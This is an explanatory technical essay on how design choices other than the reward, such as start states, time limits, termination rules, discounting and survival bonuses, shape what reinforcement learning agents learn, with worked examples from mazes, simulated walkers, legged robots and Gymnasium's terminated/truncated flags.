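# How environment, curriculum and episode design carry intent in reinforcement learning

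## What does a designer choose besides the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The rule that computes each reward is the reward function. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models.

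Designers usually treat the reward function as the statement of what they want, because the agent learns to collect reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, asks how to write one that captures human intentions, a question with a large literature. But a designer also has to build the environment, which involves many more decisions. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, studied simulated walking bodies and described what an agent learns as the joint product of the environment and the learning algorithm. They list eight choices a designer has to make when translating an intent into an environment. One of them, a bonus for staying upright, belongs to the reward. The other seven are where each attempt starts, what the agent senses, how often it acts, when an attempt ends, whether the task gets harder in stages, what kind of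 command the agent issues and how strong its joints are. Each of these seven is an example of an implicit channel, a design choice other than the reward that affects which behaviour the agent learns.

### A robot in a maze

Suppose a designer wants a robot to find its way out of mazes. The robot moves one square per time step. The state is the complete situation at a given step, including the positions of every wall, the exit and the robot. The robot's camera shows only the corridor ahead, and this partial view is its observation. Its action is the direction it moves. The reward is 1 on the step that takes it through the exit and 0 on every other step. An episode is one attempt, from a start state until the simulator resets the maze.

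The robot's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step it lies in the future.

Many algorithms work by estimating the value of each state, meaning the return that the agent can expect from there. With γ = 0.9, and for a robot that walks straight out, the square next to the exit has a value of 1, the square before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The robot starts without these numbers. Say that all its estimates begin at zero and that it wanders at random. The first time it stumbles through the exit, the algorithm raises the estimate for the last square towards 1. In some later episode the robot steps onto that square from the one before. It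 receives no reward for the step, but the algorithm can use the estimate it already has for the next state, and so moves the estimate for the earlier square towards 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Updating one estimate from another in this way is bootstrapping. Over many episodes the estimates spread backwards from the exit through the squares that the robot visits, and the policy shifts towards moves that lead to higher values. (Other algorithms wait until the episode is over and average whole returns.)

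An agent of this kind is model-free. As Roy explains, it learns directly from samples of interaction, without knowing or trying to learn the probabilities that govern the environment. It gets observations, rewards for the actions it took, and a signal when an episode ends. It has no concept of a maze or an exit, and it never receives a description of the task or the code of the reward function.

A designer may define the reward for every conceivable maze, but only its values in situations the robot actually meets during training affect learning. If the code contains a penalty of 10 for falling down a staircase, and no training maze has a staircase, training proceeds exactly as if the penalty did not exist. Whatever the robot does at its first staircase is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. Language models are a partial exception, because they start reinforcement learning with a great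 deal of knowledge from earlier training and can read a description of the task in their prompt. Even for them, the reward can only reinforce behaviour that occurs in training.

### The training objective in full

Textbooks often write the quantity that the agent maximizes in a short form, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]: the expected sum of discounted rewards under the policy π. In this form the reward looks like the designer's only real contribution. Most of the others are inside the symbol E, which stands for an average over everything that can happen in training. Written out, the objective is

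J(π) = E[ Σₜ₌₀ᵀ γᵗ rₜ ], where λ ~ Λ, s₀ ~ ρ(λ), aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The notation is adapted slightly from *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025), and it is easiest to read in the order a simulator runs the steps.

Before each episode, the simulator draws a level λ from the training distribution Λ. A level is one concrete configuration of the environment. In the maze example of *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), each level is a maze layout that determines where the goal and obstacles are, while the rules of movement and the reward function stay the same. The simulator then draws a start state s₀ from the distribution ρ, which can depend on the level. At each step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and the policy turns it into an action aₜ. An agent with memory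 can also use its earlier observations and actions, as in the version of the objective in *TRACED* (2025). The environment then returns a reward rₜ and moves to the next state. The sum of rewards stops at the last step, T.

An episode can end in two ways. Termination is an ending that belongs to the task, after which no more reward is available, as when the robot gets out of the maze. Truncation is an ending that the designer imposes, typically with a time limit, although the task could have continued. The formula does not distinguish the two. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual mathematics treats any ending as entry into a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero.

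| Where the channel enters | What the designer decides | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Λ, the training distribution | How often each level comes up | Mostly small mazes, with the exit in a corner |
| ρ, the start states | Where an episode begins | Always at the centre, or on any square |
| oₜ, the observations | What the agent can sense | The corridor ahead, a full map, a clock |
| T, through the time limit | How long an episode can last | 50 steps or 5,000 |
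| T, through the termination rule | Which events end the task | Only the exit, or also a collision |
| γ, the discount factor | How much delayed rewards count | 0.9 or 0.99 |

The designer can change every row of the table without changing the reward function. Take the discount factor, for example. With γ = 1 and no time limit, a robot that gets out on its tenth step and one that gets out on its ten-thousandth both earn a return of 1, so the robot gains nothing by being fast. With γ = 0.9, the faster robot earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the slower one practically nothing. The designer has expressed a preference for speed only through γ. But γ also limits how far ahead the robot can usefully plan. Roy gives the rule of thumb that rewards matter over roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, an exit 200 steps away adds less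 than a billionth to the return.

Every designer must choose a training distribution, Λ. The set of possible levels is usually very large or even continuous, so training on all of them is infeasible and, as *PACE* (2026) notes, the agent sees only a small subset. Λ can also change during training, in which case it is called a curriculum. Monette and colleagues write it as Λ(y), where y is a parameter that their algorithm adjusts as the agent improves. Only the training distribution appears in J, but the designer ultimately cares about behaviour in the mazes where the robot will work. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) therefore uses separate distributions for training and evaluation.

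### Three ways in which a channel acts

A design choice other than the reward, such as a time limit, can change which policy is best. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move gives a reward of -1. If episodes last only three steps, the best policy is to go to the closest goal when it is within reach and otherwise to stay put. With the same rewards and no time limit, the best policy is to go to the goal worth 50.

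A channel can also leave several policies equally good, or nearly so, in training, so that something other than the reward determines which one is learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner take the same moves in most of the training mazes, so their returns barely differ. The structure of the network, the details of the algorithm or chance may determine which one the mouse learns. If it learns to go to the corner, and does so competently in new mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, the result is goal misgeneralization.

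Finally, a channel can determine which good policy the learner reaches, or whether it reaches one at all. Reda and colleagues trained simulated walkers whose policies set target angles for their joints. A walker could stay upright, and so earn the bonus for not falling, by holding one set of angles, and training tended to get stuck on that behavior. They therefore trained first from a wider range of starting poses, until the agent had mastered a basic gait, and then returned to the original task, with its nearly constant starting pose and its reward unchanged.

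The same setting can act in more than one of these ways, as start states show. For an agent that sees the full state, in a task without a time limit, changing the start-state distribution ρ should not change which policy is best, because some policy is optimal from every state. But states that the agent never visits from its usual starting points contribute nothing to J, so policies that differ only in those states are tied. Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker from nearly identical poses, then tested it from poses with joint angles drawn from half of the permitted range. It scored 199, against 1,792 for a walker trained on that wider range. However, a simulated half-cheetah trained from the narrow range scored 2,118 when tested over the full range of joint angles, slightly more than the 2,002 scored by one trained on the full range.

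These differences affect how a designer can fix an unwelcome result. If a channel has changed which policy is best, a stronger learning algorithm will only follow the changed objective more closely. More training of the same kind won't break a tie either, because the tied policies earn the same return however long training lasts. The designer has to add levels or start states in which their returns differ. A better algorithm or more exploration may solve the problem without any change to the environment only when the problem is that a good policy is hard to reach.

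### What "intent" means

It is more useful to define the intended behaviour as the behaviour the designer would endorse on seeing it than as what the designer had in mind when writing the reward. Roy explains that a practitioner pictures certain scenarios and writes a reward function that would encourage the right behaviour in them, but an agent that explores a large environment will end up in circumstances that nobody pictured. The designer had no particular behaviour in mind for most of these. The maze designer, for example, may never have considered that the robot could climb over a wall, but could still watch a recording of it and say whether this counts as getting out of the maze.

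This definition has its own weaknesses. Two members of a design team may disagree about the recording, and either may approve of behaviour whose harmful effects are out of view. But it does not require the designer to have written the intent down, so we can still ask whether a time limit or a set of mazes has served that intent. Formal work tends to use a narrower definition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent what the designer wants as a reward function, the "true goal", and assume that the training signal reliably favours it. This lets them prove theorems, but it assumes that some reward function expresses the intent, and a separate body of theory addresses what rewards can express.

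Intent in this sense also differs from performance, which most studies of environment design measure. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) reports a consensus that environment design affects training performance, but calls the topic underexplored. A high score shows that the agent does well according to the reward in the levels used to test it, but not that the designer would endorse how it behaves there or anywhere else.

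Designers can deliberately express intent through choices other than the reward. The Atari 2600 console, whose games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, is deterministic, so an agent could in principle succeed by overfitting to one fixed sequence of events. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recounts that the developers of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning system, addressed this by starting each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. They wanted an agent that could play from varied positions, so they varied where it started, which is to say they changed the initial-state distribution, ρ.

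A setting can also push the agent towards behaviour that the designer would reject. Pardo and colleagues describe a common mistake. A designer wants a robot to keep walking indefinitely and uses a time limit only to give it varied experience, but the learning algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending. The robot then learns to do well within the time limit and ignores any reward that would have come afterwards.

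Some settings influence behaviour even though nobody chose them for that purpose. Several Atari games give the player more than one life, and the software that connects an agent to the game can be set to end the episode when the player loses one. With this option on, the agent is trained as if no reward could follow the loss of a life. With it off, play continues, and losing a life matters only if it delays or prevents later reward. Castro found that the option can have a large effect on an agent's score, and that it is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, two widely used software libraries, but on by default in two others, CleanRL and StableBaselines3. A researcher who picks one of these libraries for convenience therefore also picks a default for how much losing a life matters in training.

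## What does ending an episode tell the agent?

When an episode terminates there is no next state to bootstrap from, so the algorithm updates its estimate from the last reward alone. Reda and colleagues write the target of the update as

y = r + γ · I · Q(next state)

where Q is the estimated return from the next state onwards, and I is a switch that is 0 if the step ended the task and 1 otherwise. Setting I to 0 has the same effect as moving the agent to the inescapable zero-reward state that Pardo and colleagues describe. The zero takes effect even though nobody wrote it into the reward function.

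When an episode ends, the agent receives zero further reward, and whether that is good or bad depends on what it would have received by continuing. The ending leaves it 20 worse off if it would have gained 20 more, and 20 better off if it would have lost 20. Termination is therefore a punishment when each step brings a positive reward and a relief when each step brings a negative one.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest expected return. They define death as the point at which the environment stops sending the agent anything, and show that the agent values death exactly like a state with a reward of 0 for ever. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids certain death. If they are all negative,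 it takes any action that brings certain, immediate death. This surprised them because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences. Their agent is too powerful to build, but the argument depends only on the value of 0 after death, and ordinary learning programs also assign a value of 0 to what follows the end of an episode.

### Adding a constant to every reward

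Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward on every step. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, every policy's return changes by the same amount, which is T × c without discounting and c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with it, so the ranking of policies stays the same. TUM's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6* includes a standard exercise on whether the signs of the rewards matter or only the intervals between them. In a task of fixed length, only the intervals matter. But if the agent's actions affect T, the signs matter too, because a policy with longer episodes collects the constant more often.

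To see how much, take an agent with γ = 0.99 that is standing at an exit. It can leave at once, which ends the episode with a return of 0. It can walk d steps to a goal, where it collects 50 and the episode also ends. Or it can wander about for ever. Every step it takes brings a reward of c. Wandering for ever is then worth c/(1 − γ) = 100c, and walking to the goal is worth

V(d) = 100c + γᵈ(50 − 100c)

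| Reward per step | Leave at once | Wander for ever | Walk to the goal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −100 | 150γᵈ − 100 | The goal if it is at most 40 steps away, otherwise the exit |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50γᵈ | The goal, at any distance |
| +1 | 0 | 100 | 100 − 50γᵈ | Wander for ever |

With a reward of −1 per step, heading for the goal returns about 0.3 from 40 steps away and about −0.7 from 41, so beyond 40 steps the agent does better by leaving. With a reward of +1 per step, the agent avoids the goal even from one step away, because reaching it returns 50.5 and staying alive returns 100. The agent starts avoiding the goal when the reward per step, c, rises above 0.5, the value at which wandering forever returns exactly as much as the goal.

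If the agent instead kept receiving c after reaching the goal or leaving through the exit, all three options would include the same 100c. The goal would add 50γᵈ, so the agent would walk to the goal whatever the value of c. The reversals in the table therefore happen only because ending the episode stops the agent from receiving c.

### The survival bonus

Designers of simulated walkers often add a constant of this kind on purpose. In Walker2D, a standard simulation of a two-legged body, a fall ends the episode. The reward increases with forward speed and decreases with effort, unnecessary collisions and joints near their limits. It also includes a survival bonus for each time step the walker stays up. Reda and colleagues trained walkers with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested them all without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. Walkers trained with the default bonus of 1 did far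 better than the others. Those trained with no bonus fell forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced without ever taking a step.

A rough calculation helps explain why. The experiments used γ = 0.99, so an agent that stays up indefinitely earns up to 100 in discounted bonuses at the default setting and up to 500 at the higher one. With a bonus of 5, a movement that raises the chance of falling by one percentage point can lower expected return by 5, and a beginner's first attempts at a step raise that chance by much more. With no bonus, a fall forfeits only future progress, which a beginner cannot yet make, while toppling forwards brings some speed immediately.

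This effect is milder than the one in the table. Walking is still the better policy at a bonus of 5, because a walker that doesn't fall collects the same bonus as one that stands still, plus the reward for speed. Reda and colleagues therefore describe falling and standing still as local minima, meaning behaviours in which training gets stuck. The result comes from one simulated body and one learning algorithm, and another algorithm might get stuck at different bonus values.

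The bonus is part of the reward, but its effect depends on the termination rule. The simulated half-cheetah has no such rule, so its episodes end only at a time limit. Adding a constant to each of its rewards would raise the return of running, standing and lying on its back by the same amount.

### When the reward comes from demonstrations

In imitation learning, the designer supplies examples of good behaviour instead of a reward function. Adversarial imitation learning methods train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator gives each action a score D between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions that look more like the expert's. A formula turns D into a reward, which the agent learns to maximise.

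Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the common formulas for turning the discriminator's output D into a reward fix the reward's sign regardless of what the discriminator learns. The formula −log(1 − D) is always positive, and log D is always negative. Since the end of an episode is implicitly worth zero, the first formula encourages the agent to stay alive and the second encourages it to finish early, whatever the expert did.

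They illustrate the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward step a reward of about zero because the expert never took it. But with the positive formula, the step from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30 each time, and the step to the goal earns about 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the detour has a return of about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for the expert's route. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were below about 2% of the reward for the step to the goal.

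One of their experiments used no demonstrations. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so that the agent received the same positive reward on every step, and trained it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The only information about the task in its training signal was when the episode ended. Hopper's scoring includes a survival bonus, so the agent earned part of its score just by staying up. This also means that a method of this kind can appear to have learned from an expert when much of its score is due to the way episodes end.

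The same formula fails when the task is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues tested it on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, one in which the arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible and another in which it pushed one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to recover the behaviour. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the rewards are mostly negative because the discriminator can easily detect the agent's clumsy actions, so agents often learned to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

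To fix this, they add an explicit end state to both the expert's and the agent's recorded episodes. They let the discriminator learn a reward for that state, as for any other, instead of assuming that the end is worth zero. If the expert's episodes usually finish at the goal, reaching the end looks like expert behaviour and earns reward. Ending an episode by falling doesn't if the expert never falls. With this change the agent quickly learned both arm tasks. The drawback, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes, is that someone has to modify each environment to add the extra states.

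### Losing a life in Atari games

Some software libraries end an Atari episode by default when the player loses a life, and others don't. This setting determines how much future reward the agent loses along with the life. In a game where the agent mostly gains points, ending the episode takes away all the reward it could still have collected. If the episode continues, the main loss is that the game will be over sooner. If that moment is 1,000 steps away, a discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the reward lost there to about 0.00004 of its size, so the agent has almost no incentive to avoid losing the life.

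Castro reports the large effect on scores after training DQN in Dopamine with the option on and off, five runs each. The comparison is presented as learning curves, without a figure for the size of the gap. It also doesn't show which setting is closer to what a designer wants. A designer who wants the highest score over a whole game might trade one life for a lot of points, but an agent that treats every life as its last will pass up that trade. However, an agent that gets little signal from losing a life may take much longer to learn to dodge.

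### Termination as a way to state limits

Ending the episode when a walker falls is a simple way to express that it shouldn't fall. Sun, Xu and colleagues studied this practice as a general method for constraints in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021). They distinguish loose constraints, which the best policy would respect anyway, from tight ones, which change the best policy. Not falling is a loose constraint for a simulated runner, since a runner on the ground makes no progress, and ending the episode there mainly saves training time. Avoiding lava between an agent and its goal is a tight constraint, because the shortest route crosses the lava. Sun and colleagues proved that ending the episode at a violation gives the same best policy as the constrained task if the reward for ending is low enough. A reward of zero may be too high, because if obeying the constraint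 means a negative return, an agent does better to break it and end the episode, just as the agent at the exit left when each step had a reward of −1.

A legged robot has dozens of limits, and an untrained one breaks some of them all the time. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, therefore made the ending a matter of degree. At each step they compute a termination probability

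δ = maxᵢ pᵢ · min(excessᵢ / worstᵢ, 1)

For each limit i, the excess is how far the robot is over the limit, the worst is a running average of the largest recent excess, and p is the highest termination probability that the limit can produce. The method multiplies the reward on that step and all later reward by 1 − δ, where δ is the termination probability. The simulation continues, and only the learning algorithm treats the episode as partly over.

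A robot that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 has a discounted return of 100. If p is 0.25 and the robot exceeds a limit by half as much as the worst recent violation, δ is 0.125 and that one step lowers its return by 12.5. If it did the same on every step, its return would be about 6.5. Chane-Sane and colleagues set hard limits, with p = 1, on collisions of the knees or body and on excessive force on the feet. For all other limits, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

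The first test of the method used a simulated four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraint terms. The robot earned no reward when any violation ended the episode outright, or when every limit was hard. Beyond a hard limit, every action is worth zero, including the one that would bring the robot back, so the robot has nothing to learn from. With graded termination, it earned a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. With an established alternative that changes the learning algorithm, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time.

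The trained policies succeeded in 79% of attempts on the real robot, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. When Chane-Sane and colleagues also expressed the task, following a commanded speed, as a constraint, success rose to 91%, but the robot exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of the time, up from 0.5%. They also taught it to crouch by adding a limit on its body height.

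They also used limits to specify a walking style, such as keeping the body level, and switched these limits off on uneven ground. When they left the limits on everywhere, success on the obstacles fell to 34%, because a robot can't climb onto a platform without tilting. *LoComposition* (2026), a later study of four-legged walking, uses constraints only for operational limits and does not prescribe a gait.

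Other groups adopted the method quickly, partly because it takes only a few lines of code. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses the same formula for legged robots that also handle objects, and *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for a walking robot with an arm. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) address a more demanding version of the lunar task in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. In simulation, their robot broke no hard limits and spent as little as a tenth of the time over its soft limits as one trained without constraints.

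Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found that the formula can make breaking a limit increase the robot's reward. Robot designers commonly subtract penalties from the reward, for example for using too much power, and the factor 1 − δ shrinks these penalties along with everything else. If a step earns 1 for the task and −3 for power, its total is −2, and breaking a hard limit raises that to 0. Power use rises with torque and joint speed, which many of the limits restrict, so the formula reduces the power penalty when the robot is using a lot of power. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replaced every penalty with a positive reward for the opposite behaviour, such as a bonus that shrinks as power use grows.

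Adding a constant to make all rewards positive would also remove the trap, but it has a side effect. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that, in methods of this type, adding a constant κ to every reward adds exactly κ times the probability of survival to the (suitably scaled) objective. A larger constant therefore makes the agent sacrifice more task performance to stay within its limits. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume non-negative rewards and treat this as no real restriction for any reward with a lower bound. This is mathematically fair, but a designer who shifts the rewards to satisfy the assumption also changes how cautious the robot will be.

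### How bad is the forbidden event?

A termination rule identifies what the agent should avoid, but it doesn't let the designer set how bad each event is. When an episode ends, the agent loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. For a walker that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, a fall loses it up to 100, whether the fall scuffs a knee or destroys a motor. The same fall loses it less than 5 if it happens five steps before the task would have finished. The agent also keeps the reward it collected before the ending, so a robot that can earn 10 by a leap it cannot land, or 5 in total by staying on its feet, does best to leap. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues describe hard limits as leaving no room for a trade-off against the task, but this is true only of reward still to come.

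Graded termination does respond to severity, but only relative to recent violations, because the formula divides each excess by the recent worst. Exceeding a torque limit by 1 newton-metre gives δ = 0.025 when the recent worst is 10 and δ = 0.25 when it is 1. The same excess is therefore penalized more as the robot improves, which is useful for learning but means that δ doesn't measure damage. The formula also takes the maximum over all limits, so breaking five at once is penalized no more than breaking only the worst one. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) counts this as an advantage, because a designer can add limits without retuning the others. Taking the maximum is a poor fit if the harms add up.

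A high chance of survival also doesn't guarantee a small total violation. Milosevic and colleagues show that even in an environment with two states and two actions, the survival probability can stay fixed while the total violation grows without bound. Suppose the probability of continuing after a violation of size x is e⁻ˣ. The probability of surviving an episode is then about 0.00005 if the total violation is 10, and practically zero if it is 1,000. The second episode is a hundred times worse by the designer's measure, but the survival probabilities are so close that the agent can hardly distinguish the two. The paper concludes that when a total has to stay within a budget, as with fuel or exposure to something harmful, the designer needs a method that adds up the amounts.

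When an event resets the simulation, the agent doesn't learn what to do after it. Sun and colleagues accept this, arguing that an ideal policy never breaks its constraints. But real policies sometimes break them, and a real robot's motors keep running after it falls. If every fall in training ended the episode, the robot's behaviour on the ground is a by-product of what it learned while standing, and that behaviour will go unnoticed unless someone tests the robot with early termination turned off.

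## What does the length of an episode teach?

Some episodes end because of an event, such as a walker falling, but many end only because time runs out. In a timed race, the time limit is part of the task, and nothing after the finish counts. For a robot that should keep walking indefinitely, the limit is only a training aid. Pardo and colleagues showed that these two cases need different learning rules, and that common practice used neither.

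### Two update rules

If the limit is part of the task, the agent has to observe how much time is left. (The number of steps taken so far works just as well if the limit never changes.) If the limit is only a training aid, the agent needs no clock, but the algorithm has to treat running out of time as an interruption and bootstrap from the state in which the episode stopped. With r for the last reward and V for the estimated value, the targets of the updates are:

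| | Limit is part of the task | Limit is only a training aid |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself ends | y = r | y = r |
| Time runs out | y = r | y = r + γ · V(next state) |
| Any other step | y = r + γ · V(next state, time left − 1) | y = r + γ · V(next state) |

Pardo and colleagues call the first approach time-awareness and the second partial-episode bootstrapping. The common mistake is to set y = r when time runs out but not show the agent how much time remains. The agent then cannot distinguish a state with 200 steps left from the same state with one step left. If the reward is 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the state's value is about 87 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the algorithm learns a single estimate that is some average of the two.

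The average also shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. When an agent stays on its starting square for a whole episode of T steps, one in T of its steps from that square ends the episode, but none do when it always leaves at once. This is a problem for algorithms that store past steps to learn from later, because the old records reflect how often time ran out under an old policy. In one gridworld with a limit of 200 steps, enlarging the store badly slowed learning, but its size made almost no difference once the algorithm bootstrapped past the limit.

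### One reward function, three policies

The Last Moment problem is a minimal example of a task in which the agent needs to know how much time is left. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. In an episode of ten steps, the best plan is to wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a return of 1. Jumping at once returns 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that doesn't know the time sees the same state A at every step, so the best it can do is never jump. Never jumping is also the right answer if the designer meant the task to go on indefinitely with the same rewards. In that case, an agent that jumps on the tenth step avoids the later penalties only because the episode ends there.

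The small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, which Pardo and colleagues call the Two-Goal Gridworld, distinguishes all the possibilities. They trained three agents on it with the same algorithm, rewards and three-step episodes.

| How the algorithm handles the limit | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the time left | Go to the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Running out of time is an interruption | Go to the goal worth 50 from anywhere |
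| Running out of time is an ending, and the agent has no clock | Go to the closest goal, even when it is too far away |

The first two policies are each optimal under one interpretation of the time limit. With no limit, even an agent next to the smaller goal and seven moves from the larger one does better by walking to the larger one, since that returns about 40 and the smaller goal returns 19.

The third policy is wrong under either reading. A square next to the larger goal gets its correct value of 49. On the other squares, the agent is equally often on its first, second or third step, so a third of the updates there do not bootstrap:

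V = ⅔ · (−1 + 0.99 · V(best neighbour)) + ⅓ · (−1)

This gives estimates of about 31 for a square two moves from the larger goal, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. An agent four moves away cannot arrive in three steps, so its best return is 0, which it gets by staying where it is. Because its estimate is 12, it sets off anyway and loses 3 without reaching the goal. Algorithms that average whole returns avoid this error, but they still fail at the Last Moment problem if they can't observe the time.

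A clock also lets an agent take more risk as a deadline approaches. In another of the paper's tasks, a car is stuck in a queue, nine slots from its exit. Waiting moves it up one slot half of the time. Overtaking succeeds 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash, and the only reward is for reaching the exit. When the car is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first, which gives it a 90% chance of getting out, against 88% if it overtakes at once. The agent with a clock learned to adapt to the time left. Agents without one settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking that varied with the random seed.

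### A dive at the finish

The same difference shows up in simulated robots. Pardo and colleagues set a limit of 300 steps on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes also end when it falls. The agent that could see the time left hopped forward efficiently, then threw itself forward just before the limit, which they call a "photo finish". It would have hit the ground if the simulation had continued. The agent that couldn't see the time left did not learn to dive. When it was also trained without discounting, it sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for not falling. Whether the dive counts as a success depends on whether the designer wanted a 300-step sprint or a robot that can get around.

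For the robot that should keep going, the remedy is to bootstrap past the limit. Pardo and colleagues state in their introduction that a hopper trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The experiment they describe in detail used 300-step training episodes and test episodes of up to a million steps. The agent scored well above one that treated the limit as an ending, but the score was a discounted return with γ = 0.99. Rewards after the first thousand steps add almost nothing to that score, so a robot that fell after two thousand steps would score almost the same as one that never fell. The 300-step experiment therefore supports the more modest claim that short training episodes can produce a good long-running gait, and the million-step claim rests on the introduction's statement about the 200-step run.

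A third task doesn't depend on that kind of score. The agent pushes a cube to a target, which then moves somewhere else, and the task never ends. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped past the limit reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Reda and colleagues repeated the comparison with TD3, a different learning algorithm, in a different physics simulator. In their update rule, they left the switch I at 1 when time ran out. Performance improved significantly, most of all for the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", which reach the limit of 1,000 steps more easily than the others. This is to be expected, because the mistake can only do harm in episodes that last until the limit.

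Bootstrapping past a time limit relies on the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped, and that estimate is only as good as the agent's experience of what comes next. If every episode starts in the same place and lasts 50 steps, the agent never reaches states that are 60 steps away. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the start states as well.

### How "done" became two signals

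For years, OpenAI's Gym library, the most widely used interface between agents and environments, made this mistake easy. After each action, it gave the learning program an observation, a reward, some extra information and a flag called "done", which meant only that the environment needed a reset. The extra information recorded whether the task had ended or time had run out, but many programmers never checked it. They wrote the target as r + γ · (1 − done) · V(next state), which wrongly drops the last term when time runs out, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains.

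The Farama Foundation took over the library and now maintains its successor, Gymnasium. The foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* state that most deep reinforcement learning implementations contain the error. When its developers searched for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022, only one of the top four results handled termination and truncation correctly. Since version 0.26, the library has returned two separate flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and only "terminated" should switch off bootstrapping.

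According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, the developers rejected designs that would have kept old programs running, such as a "done" flag with a hidden extra value. Old code would have continued to ignore the difference between termination and truncation without raising an error, so nobody would have had a reason to fix it. Newer libraries follow the same convention. *Jaxnasium* (2026) also saves the last observation of each episode, because its environments reset automatically and the algorithm would otherwise have only the first observation of the next episode to bootstrap from.

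Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a car that has to complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If crossing the finish line counts as termination, the car can cross it on a course that would end in a crash a moment later. If it counts as truncation, the car has to drive as though the race would continue, so it finishes a little slower and more safely.

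Even with two flags, the designer has to specify which of these is intended. Gymnasium's standard time limit reports truncation, but the Farama Foundation notes that a limit built into the task is really a termination, and that the agent then needs to observe the time left. An optional component in the library adds the time to the agent's observations. A designer with a real deadline therefore has to change two defaults. If both are left unchanged, an algorithm that uses the flags correctly will train the agent to carry on indefinitely.

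### Limits on the length of an answer

The same problem arises when developers train language models to reason. Here an episode is one answer, including the reasoning the model writes before its conclusion. Its length is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program checks the final result. Developers cap the length to save computing time, and an answer that hits the cap usually has no final result to check.

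Bootstrapping past the cap requires an estimate of how promising the unfinished reasoning is. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, doesn't produce one. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Developers therefore have to decide how to score an unfinished answer.

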